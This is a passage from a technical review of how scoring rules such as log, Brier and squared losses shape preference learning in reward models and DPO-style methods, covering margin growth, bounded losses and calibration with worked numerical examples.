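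The theorem depends on three assumptions. Training must behave as if it minimised the expected loss plus a fixed penalty for learning, which represents regularisation, limited capacity and limited data. Making the loss reflect how bad each error is for the user must make the loss's entropy curve bend less sharply at every probability. And one of the two resulting models must be at least as informative as the other, which can fail when a model can learn either of two distinctions but not both.

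The second assumption depends on scale, as does the comparison of the log and Brier losses. For the weighted log loss, the paper shows that the assumption holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 1 and 0.2 satisfy it, but weights of 5 and 1 do not, even though they have the same ratio and the same optimal output. With the larger weights, the curve bends more sharply than it does under the ordinary log loss, and the weighted model can become the more informative one. The paper suggests testing whether its explanation applies by comparing the two models' calibrated predictions. If neither set is consistently more spread out than the other, the explanation does not apply.

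The disagreement with Elliott and colleagues arises from the kind of error the model makes. In the theorem, a prediction is always the true probability given what the model has learned, so costly learning makes predictions vaguer but never systematically wrong. The misspecified models in the simulations are systematically wrong, predicting 0.61 where the true probability is 0.73, and applying a threshold to the wrong number leads to the wrong decision. If a developer can correct the probabilities after training, the case for leaving the costs out is strong. Correction works for σ(θX) because a higher X always means a higher true probability. In the four-ranking example, relabelling margins with better probabilities can't restore A to first place, because the order of the rewards stays the same.

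A tailored rule can also be strictly proper, unlike the weighted log loss. If it puts more weight near one threshold and less elsewhere, its entropy curve bends more sharply near that threshold and less sharply elsewhere, and the theorem does not determine which rule is better. Such tailoring makes most sense when the model is known to be wrong and the use is fixed. For instance, if a developer will use the reward model only to choose between close candidates, extra weight on thresholds near one half directs the model's limited capacity to those choices.

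The paper accepts one reason to build the costs in even when the model is right: people may not use probabilities well. It cites radiologists who overrode confident, accurate AI predictions with worse judgements of their own. If reading a detailed forecast takes more effort than the detail is worth, a less informative model with the costs built in can lead to better decisions.

For language models, the advice to decide after training how much each kind of error matters fits a separate scorer, such as a classifier that decides whether to show a response, because an operator can change its threshold without retraining it. The advice fits DPO less easily, because training turns the fitted preferences directly into a policy. The paper treats RLHF as a way to build one objective into the generator. This helps when the objective is correct and stable, but strong optimisation makes the model less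 useful for users who want a different balance, such as more caution and less detail. The alternative is to keep a more varied model, sample several responses and select among them for each use, which takes more computation for each question.

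## Near-certain preferences and confident errors

A reward model sometimes gives a probability of only 0.001 to the response the annotator prefers. The loss for this mistake is 6.9 under the log rule and just under 1 under the Brier rule. The rules also differ in how far they push a model that is already right toward certainty. This second difference matters most when each pair has a single label, because every preference in the dataset then looks certain.

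### How heavily to penalise a confident mistake

| Loss when the preferred response had probability q | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential on z/2 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Log | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Spherical | 0.890 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Brier | 0.810 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The case for an unbounded penalty is that very small probabilities can differ by a large factor. Suppose one model gives a probability of one in a thousand to what happened, and another gives one in a million, which is a thousand times smaller. The second model's log loss is twice the first's, but its Brier loss is only 0.002 higher. The difference between the two probabilities matters if a developer uses them to decide which answers need no human check.

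The argument for a ceiling on the loss is that without one, a few outcomes can decide the whole comparison. Suppose two models each rank the right response higher in 98 of 100 pairs. One always gives its higher-ranked response a probability of 0.999, and the other always gives it 0.95. The average log loss is 0.139 for the first model and 0.110 for the second, and the first model's two mistakes make up 99% of its total. Under the Brier rule, the first model has a slightly lower loss, at 0.0200 against 0.0205, and its probabilities are closer to the observed 98%.

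A common complaint about the log rule is that it penalizes a forecast of zero too harshly. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, replies that Laplace's rule of succession already gives a reason to avoid such forecasts. After n successes in n trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is always below 1, so failure never gets a forecast of zero.

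Machete also proves that the earlier example, with p = 0.7 and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9, follows a general pattern. For any p above one half, if one forecast is too low and another is too high by the same amount, the low forecast, which is more uncertain, has the lower expected log loss. The high forecast has the lower expected spherical loss, and the two forecasts tie under the Brier rule.

The log rule's asymmetry grows as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, a forecast of 0.999 has more than five times the excess log loss of a forecast of 0.981, whereas their excess spherical losses differ by only 4%. A more cautious forecast can have a lower expected log loss even when it is further from p, as 0.85 does compared with 0.94 at p = 0.9. If both forecasts are below p, however, the one closer to p has the lower expected log loss.

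Machete recommends choosing a scoring rule based on which error would do more harm. This leads Machete to recommend the log rule for UK droughts, which are rare, because underestimating the risk could leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical rule for extreme inflation, because overestimating the risk could start a rush to buy. A developer could apply the same reasoning to preferences and choose the log rule for a reward model whose overconfidence would do more damage than its underconfidence.

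### When each pair has one label

With one label per pair, the observed frequency is 0 or 1 whatever the true probability p. A model flexible enough to fit every label then has no finite optimum under a strictly proper rule with the sigmoid link. This is so even if every true probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, as Wills and colleagues assume.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) made this the main argument for IPO. The paper considers policies that maximise the average of a function Ψ(p), minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one drawn from the data. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). This function has no upper limit, and it rises as much between p = 0.99 and 0.9957 as between 0.5 and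 0.7.

DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). With β = 10, which is very strong regularisation, the factor is 1.15 at p = 0.8, 1.58 at p = 0.99 and 2.0 at p = 0.999. At p = 1 it is infinite for every β, so the policy never produces the second response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that regularisation weakens as preferences become more deterministic. The figures for β = 10 suggest that it weakens only slightly until p is extremely close to 1, and it fails completely only at p = 1.

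Finite data often produce a frequency of exactly 1, even when the true preference is not certain. In one published example, the true probability that the first response is preferred is 0.8, but all the labels in a small sample favour it. This happens 80% of the time with one label, 51% with three and 11% with ten. When it happens, DPO has the same optimum as if the preference were certain.

IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. The derivation gives each labelled pair two targets for the margin z: 2 for the pair as labelled and 0 for the pair reversed. These average to 1, which gives the loss (z − 1)². If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the first always wins, IPO's optimal policy produces the first with probability σ(1/β). This is 73% for β = 1 and 52% for β = 10, so β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

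This protection is incomplete. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as DPO does to some extent, but not how far either probability can move from its value under the reference model. If both probabilities fall by a factor of 100, the margin and the loss stay the same.

### How fast the margin grows

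An infinite optimum matters less if training would take a very long time to get near it. We can work out the speed with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For a pair whose first response always wins, and whose margin is equally sensitive to the parameters throughout, the margin follows

dz/dt = −L′(z).

To compare the losses fairly, scale each one so that its pull is ½ at z = 0, as in DPO.

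Under the log rule, the margin z grows at the rate dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z). When z is large, this is almost e^(−z), so e^z grows at a constant rate and z grows like log t. Under the Brier rule, dz/dt = 4e^z/(1 + e^z)³, which is almost 4e^(−2z) when z is large. Then e^(2z) grows at a constant rate, so z grows like ½ log t, half as fast as under the log rule.

KLIEP's pull never falls below ¼, so its margin grows in proportion to time. In Kim and colleagues' SBA family, any λ above 0 gives a pull of at least e^(λz)/4, which increases with the margin. The loss has no lower bound, and the margin reaches infinity no later than t = 4/λ. For the squared loss, dz/dt = (1 − z)/2, so z = 1 − e^(−t/2) and the margin stays below 1.

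| Loss | Growth at large t | z at t = 10 | z at t = 100 | z at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | stops at 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brier on σ(z) | ½ log t | 1.81 | 3.23 | 5.63 |
| Log (DPO) | log t | 2.18 | 4.57 | 9.21 |
| Exponential on z/2 | 2 log t | 2.51 | 6.52 | 15.65 |
| KLIEP | t/4 | 3.15 | 25.7 | 2,501 |
| SBA with λ = ½ | infinite at t = 6.9 | – | – | – |
| SBA with λ = 1 | infinite at t = 3.3 | – | – | – |

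In DPO, the odds of the first response rise by a factor of e^(z/β), so even logarithmic growth in z has a large effect. Under the log rule, this factor grows with training time t like t^(1/β). With β = 0.1, doubling the training time multiplies the odds by about 1,000 under the log rule and by about 32 under the Brier rule.

The growth has to come mainly from the rejected response. No response can have a probability above 1, so the preferred response can contribute only a limited amount to the margin, while the rejected response's log-probability can fall forever. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, show that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to that probability becomes infinite if β is below 1. The slope with respect to the preferred response's probability shrinks to zero. (Part of this contrast comes from the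 units. With respect to log-probabilities, the two slopes have equal size and both shrink.)

Yan and colleagues tested the idea on a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The preferred responses became more likely at first, but later lost probability along with the rejected ones. The lost probability went to two responses that never appeared in the training pairs.

Several things stop the growth in practice. Training usually ends after a limited number of steps, and raising one margin may lower others that share its parameters. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the reward model in RLHF usually underfits its labels and never gets close to the infinite rewards that would minimise the loss. They argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference model, and that DPO loses this benefit by skipping the reward model.

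Adam, a standard optimiser, can make the margin grow far faster than gradient flow predicts. It divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so when all the gradients shrink together, the steps shrink much less.

### The three-response experiment

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated the problem with a "bandit", a task with a fixed set of responses and no prompt. The data consisted of three labels: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, and repeated each run ten times. DPO converged to always producing A at every regularisation strength they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference model when the regularisation was stronger.

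If C had beaten A, the result would have been different, because the three labels would have formed a cycle. The margins around a cycle add up to zero, so they can't all grow. But a response that appears in only one pair can't belong to a cycle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that in large response spaces many responses will appear once and lose, and that DPO then drives their probability to zero.

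Another of the paper's examples, which has four responses with known preference probabilities, is harder to interpret. DPO favoured a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time. IPO favoured a response that beats all three rivals 75% of the time. The paper attributes DPO's choice to the 99% figure. However, when all pairs are equally common, the log rule ranks responses by average win rate, so its optimum should also favour the response that beats all three rivals. DPO's choice may therefore reflect uneven sampling or unfinished training.

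Tang and colleagues reran the three-response task with six losses at β = 1. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage (Brier score applied to a sigmoid) losses, the policy converged to always producing A. Under the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses, it stayed closer to the reference model. The truncated quadratic loss equals the squared loss up to z = 1 and is zero beyond that.

They explain the split by the shape of each loss at large positive margins. The first three losses keep falling, so training always widens the margin a little more. The other three level off or rise, which acts as a regulariser by stopping the margin from growing or bringing it back down.

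The next table lists these tails alongside the penalties for confident mistakes. Its last column gives the probability of A that gradient descent moves towards from a uniform start.

| Loss | Very negative margins | Very positive margins | \|f″(0)/f′(0)\| | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | grows without limit | keeps falling | 0.5 | 100% |
| Brier on σ(z) | levels off at 1 | keeps falling | 0.5 | 100% |
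| Exponential | grows without limit | keeps falling | 1 | 100% |
| Hinge | grows without limit | zero from z = 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Truncated quadratic | grows without limit | zero from z = 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Squared | grows without limit | rises after z = 1 | 1 | 56% |

The Brier loss limits the penalty for a confident mistake but doesn't stop confidence from growing. The squared loss does stop that growth, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. A developer worried about both problems needs to check how the loss behaves when the model is confidently wrong and when it is confidently right.

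### Curvature as a measure of regularisation

The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| in the table is Tang and colleagues' measure of regularisation strength, where f is the loss as a function of the margin. It comes from approximating the loss near z = 0. Write ρ for the log-ratio that DPO multiplies by β, so that z = βρ. Then

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ².

The second term moves the policy towards the preferred response, and the third keeps it near the reference model. Apart from constants, their sum is IPO's squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. The logistic loss has f′(0) = −½ and f″(0) = ¼, so the multiplier is 0.5. Near the reference model, DPO therefore needs twice IPO's β for the same regularisation.

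The ratio is 0.5 for both the logistic and Brier losses because it depends only on the link. Differentiating the earlier formula for p as a function of the optimal margin shows that the ratio is twice the slope of the link at zero. Every smooth, strictly proper loss with the sigmoid link, including KLIEP, therefore has a ratio of 0.5. The exponential loss has a ratio of 1 because its link, σ(2z), is twice as steep at zero.

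The ratio is therefore useful for matching β between losses at the start of training, but it can't be used to predict how the losses behave later. It is the same for the exponential and squared losses, although only the exponential loss pushes A's probability to 100%. It is zero for the hinge loss, which would mean no regularisation. In Tang and colleagues' language-model runs with large β, the KL divergence under the exponential loss was similar to that under the logistic loss rather than the squared loss, as the tails of the losses would suggest.

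### Are real preferences ever certain?

Tang and colleagues answer the argument for IPO by saying that real preferences are "almost never deterministic", so losses that keep falling are reasonably well behaved in practice. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) agrees that human judgements vary, but criticises DPO and similar methods for treating each recorded label as certain, even when the annotators were nearly evenly split.

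Both can be right because they describe different quantities. A pair's true p may be 0.8 while its only label gives a frequency of 1. What the model learns then depends on how well it can tell pairs apart. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar pairs, each with p = 0.8 and one label, and about 80 of the labels favour the more detailed response. A model that treats the pairs alike learns a probability of about 0.8, with a finite margin. If it instead memorises each pair, its margins grow without limit, and about 20 of them favour the response that is less likely to be preferred. The uncertainty of real preferences therefore keeps DPO's margins finite only while the model generalises across pairs.

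Some preferences are certain. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of correct and incorrect solutions in mathematics. Although driving a wrong solution's probability to zero is not harmful in itself, correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, so pushing too hard against the incorrect one can damage the correct one as well.

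### Putting a limit on the margin

Several recent methods keep a loss that falls as the margin grows, but only up to some point. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply a hinge loss to SimPO's margin, the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Once the margin exceeds a target γ, the pair contributes no gradient. The researchers show that this method is the limit of SimPO as β goes to infinity, because the logistic weight on each pair becomes a step from 1 to 0 at the target.

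In a run of 467 steps with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs beyond the target, which no longer affected training, rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. Results on Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, two open language models, improved as γ increased and then got worse. Wu and colleagues got better results by lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training. They suggest that the model needs strong updates early and protection from overfitting later.

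*ξ-DPO* (2026) limits the margin to between −1 and 1 by dividing the difference between the two rewards by the sum of their sizes. Pairs whose margin exceeds a target ξ then have gradients close to zero. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) limits how far the policy moves from an earlier version, removing a pair's gradient when the pair's probability ratio has drifted too far.

Limits can also be necessary when the target margin varies between pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, and requires the stronger preference to have at least the margin of the weaker one. Because the weaker margin can grow without limit, the loss in the DPO version fluctuated rapidly and could explode during training. To prevent this, the paper keeps the required margin between zero and a fixed maximum.

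The kind of limit affects what the model can still learn about p. A developer might use the log loss but drop the gradient of any preferred response once q reaches 0.99. If annotators disagree and the data contain many labels, the optimum is still q = p for p from 0.5 to 0.99, and q = 0.99 for any higher p. With a hinge loss, the model learns only which response annotators prefer more often.

This difference disappears when each pair has one label and the model memorises every label. Every margin then ends up at or near the limit, so its size reflects the developer's choice of limit rather than the strength of the preference. IPO has the same weakness, because it gives every memorised pair a margin of 1, which avoids infinite margins but doesn't recover p.

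*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) adds terms to the DPO loss that treat pairs of responses as tied, with half a win for each side. Under the paper's conditions, the total loss becomes infinite as any response's probability approaches zero, so the optimum stays finite. With one pair and one label, a tie term with twice the label's weight puts the optimum at q = 2/3, the same as Laplace's rule after one success. Unlike the correction in Laplace's rule, a tie term with a fixed relative weight doesn't fade as labels accumulate. With the same relative weight, a pair with p = 0.8 has its optimum at q = 0.6 even with unlimited data.

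## Whether the learned preference probabilities are calibrated

A reward model can have finite margins and still be miscalibrated. It is calibrated if the first response wins 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a 0.7 probability of winning, and likewise for every other probability. Strictly proper losses encourage calibration, but minimising one guarantees it only if the model can represent simple corrections to its own predictions. A Bradley-Terry reward model can represent just one such correction, which is multiplying all its margins by a constant.

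### Other uses of the word

Some researchers who work on DPO call implicit rewards "calibrated" when they have the right scale. Others call a language model calibrated when its confidence in its own answers matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model can be calibrated in this second sense and still mispredict which of two responses people prefer. The earlier term "classification-calibrated" is unrelated, because it describes losses rather than a model's predictions.

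Calibrated predictions can be wrong for individual pairs. If half the pairs have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.9, a model that predicts 0.7 for all of them is calibrated. A model that always predicts 0.5 is also calibrated if the order of the responses is random.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into bins, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean prediction and its share of wins, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Suppose 600 pairs have predictions near 0.60 and the first response wins 58% of them, while 400 have predictions near 0.90 and the first response wins 80%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.052.

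### Splitting a proper score in two

Take all the pairs with the same prediction q, and let c be the share that the first response wins. Their average loss is the expected loss from forecasting q when the probability is c. In the earlier picture of a curve H and its tangents, this is the height of the curve at c plus the gap d(c,q) between the tangent and the curve. Averaging over all predictions gives

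expected loss = average of d(c,q) + average of H(c).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called refinement, is low when the model sorts pairs into groups in which one outcome is much more common than the other. For the Brier rule, the first term is the average of (c − q)² and the second is the average of c(1 − c). For the log rule, they are an average KL divergence and an average entropy, respectively.

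For example, suppose p is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.6 for the other half, with the more popular response listed first. Model A cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, so it predicts 0.75 for all of them. Model B can distinguish them but doubles every margin, so it predicts 0.99 for the first kind and 0.69 for the second.

| | Miscalibration | Refinement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, model A | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
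| Brier, model B | 0.008 | 0.165 | 0.173 |
| Log, model A | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Log, model B | 0.073 | 0.499 | 0.572 |

Model B has the better Brier score, although only model A is calibrated. Under the log rule, model A has the lower loss because model B's overconfidence outweighs its ability to tell pairs apart. Halving model B's margins would calibrate it and give it the better score under both rules.

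*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives a simulated example in which two sets of predictions score equally well but differ in calibration. The true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each run had 1,000 cases. One set of predictions was too high by 0.1 throughout, and the other was too high or too low by 0.1 at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for predictions equal to the true risks. But the second set was calibrated except near 0 and 1, because the random errors cancel among cases with the same prediction.

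Brier scores from different datasets are even harder to compare. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high scored 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking scored 0.168. Osteoporosis is rarer, so its outcomes are easier to predict. Similarly, a reward model tested on close pairs will have a worse Brier score than an equally calibrated one tested on easy pairs.

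Hoessly recommends checking calibration separately, for instance by comparing the average prediction with the overall frequency of the event. This check is useless if the test set includes every pair in both orders, because the average prediction and the share of wins are then both one half.

### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

Błasiok and colleagues try to explain why many networks are well calibrated even though training leaves their predictions far from the true probabilities. They start from a consequence of the decomposition. A relabelling replaces each prediction q with a number that depends only on q. If a model is calibrated, no relabelling lowers its expected loss under a proper rule. If it isn't, replacing each q with c lowers the loss under any strictly proper rule. A model can therefore be calibrated without reaching the lowest possible loss, as long as no relabelling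 reduces the loss it has.

A network can't be expected to carry out every relabelling, since some jump wildly between neighbouring predictions. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only corrections η(q) that change no faster than q itself, a condition called 1-Lipschitz. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in squared loss from replacing q with q + η(q). They compare it with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value that the average of (y − q) · η(q) can take when η also lies between −1 and 1. This error is large when a smooth correction can track the model's mistakes. The main theorem is

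(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

Both halves come from expanding a square. Adding η to the predictions changes the squared loss by

−2 × average of (y − q)η + average of η².

The reduction in squared loss can't exceed twice the average product of the correction and the errors, which gives the upper bound. If that average is b, scaling the correction by b lowers the loss by at least 2b² − b² = b², which gives the lower bound. So if no allowed relabelling can cut a model's squared loss by more than 0.0001, the model's smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

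For the log loss, the corrections apply to the margin and may shift it by at most 4. If none of them lowers the loss by more than G, the smooth calibration error is at most √(G/2). If the corrections were applied to q instead, the log loss could improve by far more than the calibration error, so the two quantities would no longer be linked.

The smooth measure also avoids a weakness of ECE, which can change sharply when the predictions barely change. Suppose a model predicts 0.499 for pairs that the first response always wins and 0.501 for equally many that it always loses. With separate bins for the two predictions, the ECE is about 0.5. Changing both predictions to 0.5 lowers the ECE to zero. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005 before the change.

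Deep networks might meet the theorem's condition because a few extra layers can carry out a smooth relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if such a relabelling would noticeably lower the loss, training or the engineers would probably have found it. They prove a version of this for training that penalises complexity. Suppose the model class contains every allowed relabelling of its members, and no relabelling raises the penalty by more than λ. Then the model that minimises the penalised squared loss has a smooth calibration error of at most √λ.

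Simple models can be badly miscalibrated. In one of the paper's examples, an outcome never happens when x is below −1, happens half the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. A logistic regression σ(θx) has its lowest log loss when θ is about 1.45. At that value, the true frequency is 0.5 where the model predicts 0.7 and 1 where it predicts 0.9. The model can't correct this because its margin, θx, is linear in x.

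### Why the argument is weaker for reward models

A Bradley-Terry reward model has a similar limitation, however deep its network. It scores each response separately and then subtracts, so extra layers can change the margins only by changing the rewards. The only relabelling such a model can always carry out is to rescale every margin by the same factor, which takes only a change to the last layer. For example, suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and calibration requires shrinking margins of 2 to 1.5 while leaving margins of 1 alone. No rewards can do this, because the margin between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which is still 2.

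At the minimum of the log loss, then, multiplying all the margins by a single factor cannot lower the loss. So the model can't be overconfident at every margin, but it can be overconfident at some and underconfident at others. In the earlier example with true probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, a model trained with the log rule predicts 0.68 for pairs that the first response wins 90% of the time and 0.82 for pairs it wins only 60% of the time, even with unlimited data. A model that takes both responses as input together does not have this limitation.

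At the minimum of the Brier loss, rescaling the margins cannot lower the Brier loss further, but it may still lower the log loss. In the same example, dividing the Brier-trained margins by 1.5 gives exactly the log-trained margins, so the two sets differ only in scale. In the four-ranking example, they differ in more than scale, because each rule ranks a different response first.

The argument also fails when a model overfits, because calibration requires relabelling to be useless on new data, and training only makes it useless on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated because they fitted small datasets perfectly, and that current models are better calibrated because they train on so much data that their training loss is close to their loss on new data.

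Preference datasets are small by comparison, and most pairs have one label. In the earlier example of 100 similar pairs with p = 0.8, a model that memorises the labels may predict 0.99 for each recorded winner, which matches the training set almost perfectly. But if new annotators labelled the same pairs, they would agree with the recorded labels only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A single pass over the data avoids much of this problem, because the model trains on each label only once and has little chance to memorise it.

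Margins grow more slowly under the Brier rule, but this offers limited protection against overconfidence. In the earlier gradient-flow calculation, the margins at t = 100 correspond to predictions of 0.99 under the log rule and 0.96 under the Brier rule, both far above 0.68.

### Tests on reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models built on the open Qwen3 language models. The researchers trained them with the log loss on about 62,000 preference pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, including averaging several reward models. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models, all four gave an expected calibration error below 0.1. The smaller models kept most predictions near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in predictions further from 0.5.

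These figures may overstate how well the log loss calibrates models, because the researchers chose their training settings partly for calibration, requiring an ECE of no more than 0.05 on validation data. They also added regularisation, which ordinary reward-model training may lack. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from larger models partly to greater overconfidence, so its results for small models may not extend to large ones.

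In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested Bradley-Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted each model's rewards for the four responses into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. The probability that a response with reward r is the best is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four responses. They pooled these probabilities across prompts, sorted them into ten bins and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE).

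Models with lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy. The relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small error can ruin an answer, so a model's confidence predicts correctness less well.

Part of the relationship between accuracy and ECE may come from how ECE is calculated. Suppose every model gives one response a probability near 1 and the other three near 0. A model that picks the right response a fraction a of the time then has an ECE of about (1 − a)/2, half its error rate. Accuracy and ECE would rank the models identically, even though each model's confidence would be about the same whether it was right or wrong. ECE also ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't separate overconfident models from underconfident ones.

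The formula in the paper's appendix omits the exponentials and divides each reward by the sum of all four rewards. That wouldn't match Bradley-Terry training and could produce negative probabilities, so the results are meaningful only if the code used exponentials.

The test also concerns which of four responses is best, and a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on that. Thies and colleagues give an example with three responses whose six possible rankings are equally likely. A model assigns probability 1/3 to the ranking 1-2-3, 1/3 to 3-2-1 and 1/12 to each of the others. It correctly gives every pair even odds, but it gives response 2 a one-in-six chance of coming first when the true chance is one in three.

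A benchmark with known answers also can't show whether a model has learned how annotators divide. If 60% of people prefer one joke to another, a prediction of 0.6 is right, but no answer key can confirm it. Thies and colleagues mention other work that addresses this directly by training a group of reward functions whose combined prediction matches the split among annotators.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the scale of the margins. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 reward models using the Bradley-Terry loss and four variants. Some models learned from ordinary labels and others from soft targets, which use a probability such as 0.9 instead of 1. Soft targets shrank the average margin by between 7% and 22%, depending on the loss and on which pairs received which targets, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point throughout.

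None of these comparisons tests the log rule against the Brier rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) comes closer, though it uses simulated control tasks instead of language. Its method treats each label as the Bradley-Terry probability plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance, which amounts to a squared error on the probability, as in the Brier rule. The method was calibrated as well as or better than four other Bayesian deep learning methods. But it also updates the model differently, tracking uncertainty in a small set of parameters, so the result can't be attributed to the loss.

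### Rescaling after training

A developer can also correct the probabilities after training, using labelled pairs held out from it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, a 2026 paper on models that score partial solutions, describes several methods. Temperature scaling divides every margin by a single number T, chosen to minimise a measure such as the Brier score. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, so it can adjust the margins nonlinearly as well as rescale them. Histogram binning groups predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin.

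Platt scaling, an older method, fits a slope and an intercept. For randomly ordered pairs the intercept should be zero, because swapping the responses must turn q into 1 − q. With only the slope left to fit, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling.

A single temperature can greatly improve calibration when a model is overconfident throughout. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, found that the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by T = 9 reduces a margin of 9 to 1, and the predicted probability from 0.9999 to 0.73. Rescaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change the order of the predictions or the rates of false alarms and misses.

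In the 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 example, temperature scaling by log loss leaves the log-trained model unchanged (T = 1). Isotonic regression can't map the 0.82 predictions below the 0.68 ones, even though the 0.82 predictions come true less often, so its best fit replaces both with 0.8. The model is then calibrated, and its Brier loss falls from 0.188 to 0.160. The true probabilities would give a loss of 0.140, but isotonic regression can't recover them because that would require reversing the order of the margins.

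The training loss also affects how much rescaling can recover. With IPO's squared loss, each margin determines p through the link (1 + z)/2, so a developer who applies the sigmoid instead gets the wrong probability even when the margin is correct. At p = 0.8 the margin is 0.6, but σ(0.6) is 0.65. Choosing T = 0.43 corrects this pair, but a pair with p = 0.95 then comes out as 0.89. Using the right link corrects both without any fitting.

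Rescaling can recover less from a model trained with the hinge loss. With unlimited data and a flexible model, pairs with p = 0.6 and pairs with p = 0.9 both have a margin of 1. If they are equally common, T = 0.91 converts that margin to a probability of 0.75, which is calibrated. The result is model A from the earlier table. Rescaling has removed the miscalibration, but no function of the margin can restore the lost refinement, because both kinds of pair have the same margin.

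Symmetric losses such as the sigmoid loss have the same problem on a larger scale, because the margins grow until something other than the loss stops them. With rewards clipped at −20 and 20, every pair can reach a margin of 40, and it would take a temperature of about 36 to bring the predicted probability down to 0.75. In real networks some margins stay below 40, and pairs with larger margins may well have higher p. Isotonic regression can use that pattern if it exists, but neither loss guarantees it.

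Dividing a reward model's rewards by T also affects the policy trained on them, in the same way as multiplying β by T. Rescaling the margins of a finished DPO policy changes how a developer interprets them but not how the policy responds.

### Fixing the scale of implicit rewards

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use "calibrated" in *Cal-DPO* for the second property mentioned at the start. They call a policy's implicit reward, log(π/π_ref), scale-calibrated if it equals the true reward divided by β for every response. DPO can't ensure this because its loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. In their DPO runs, the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell below zero while its margin over that of the rejected responses kept growing.

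Since the true rewards are usually unknown, the method assigns ½ to the preferred response and −½ to the rejected one. Write u₁ and u₂ for their implicit rewards. The loss is

−log σ(u₁ − u₂) + (u₁ − 1/(2β))² + (u₂ + 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the squared terms are smallest when the policy makes the preferred response about 148 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected response about 1/148 as likely. These targets are the same whether the preference is 51–49 or 99–1.

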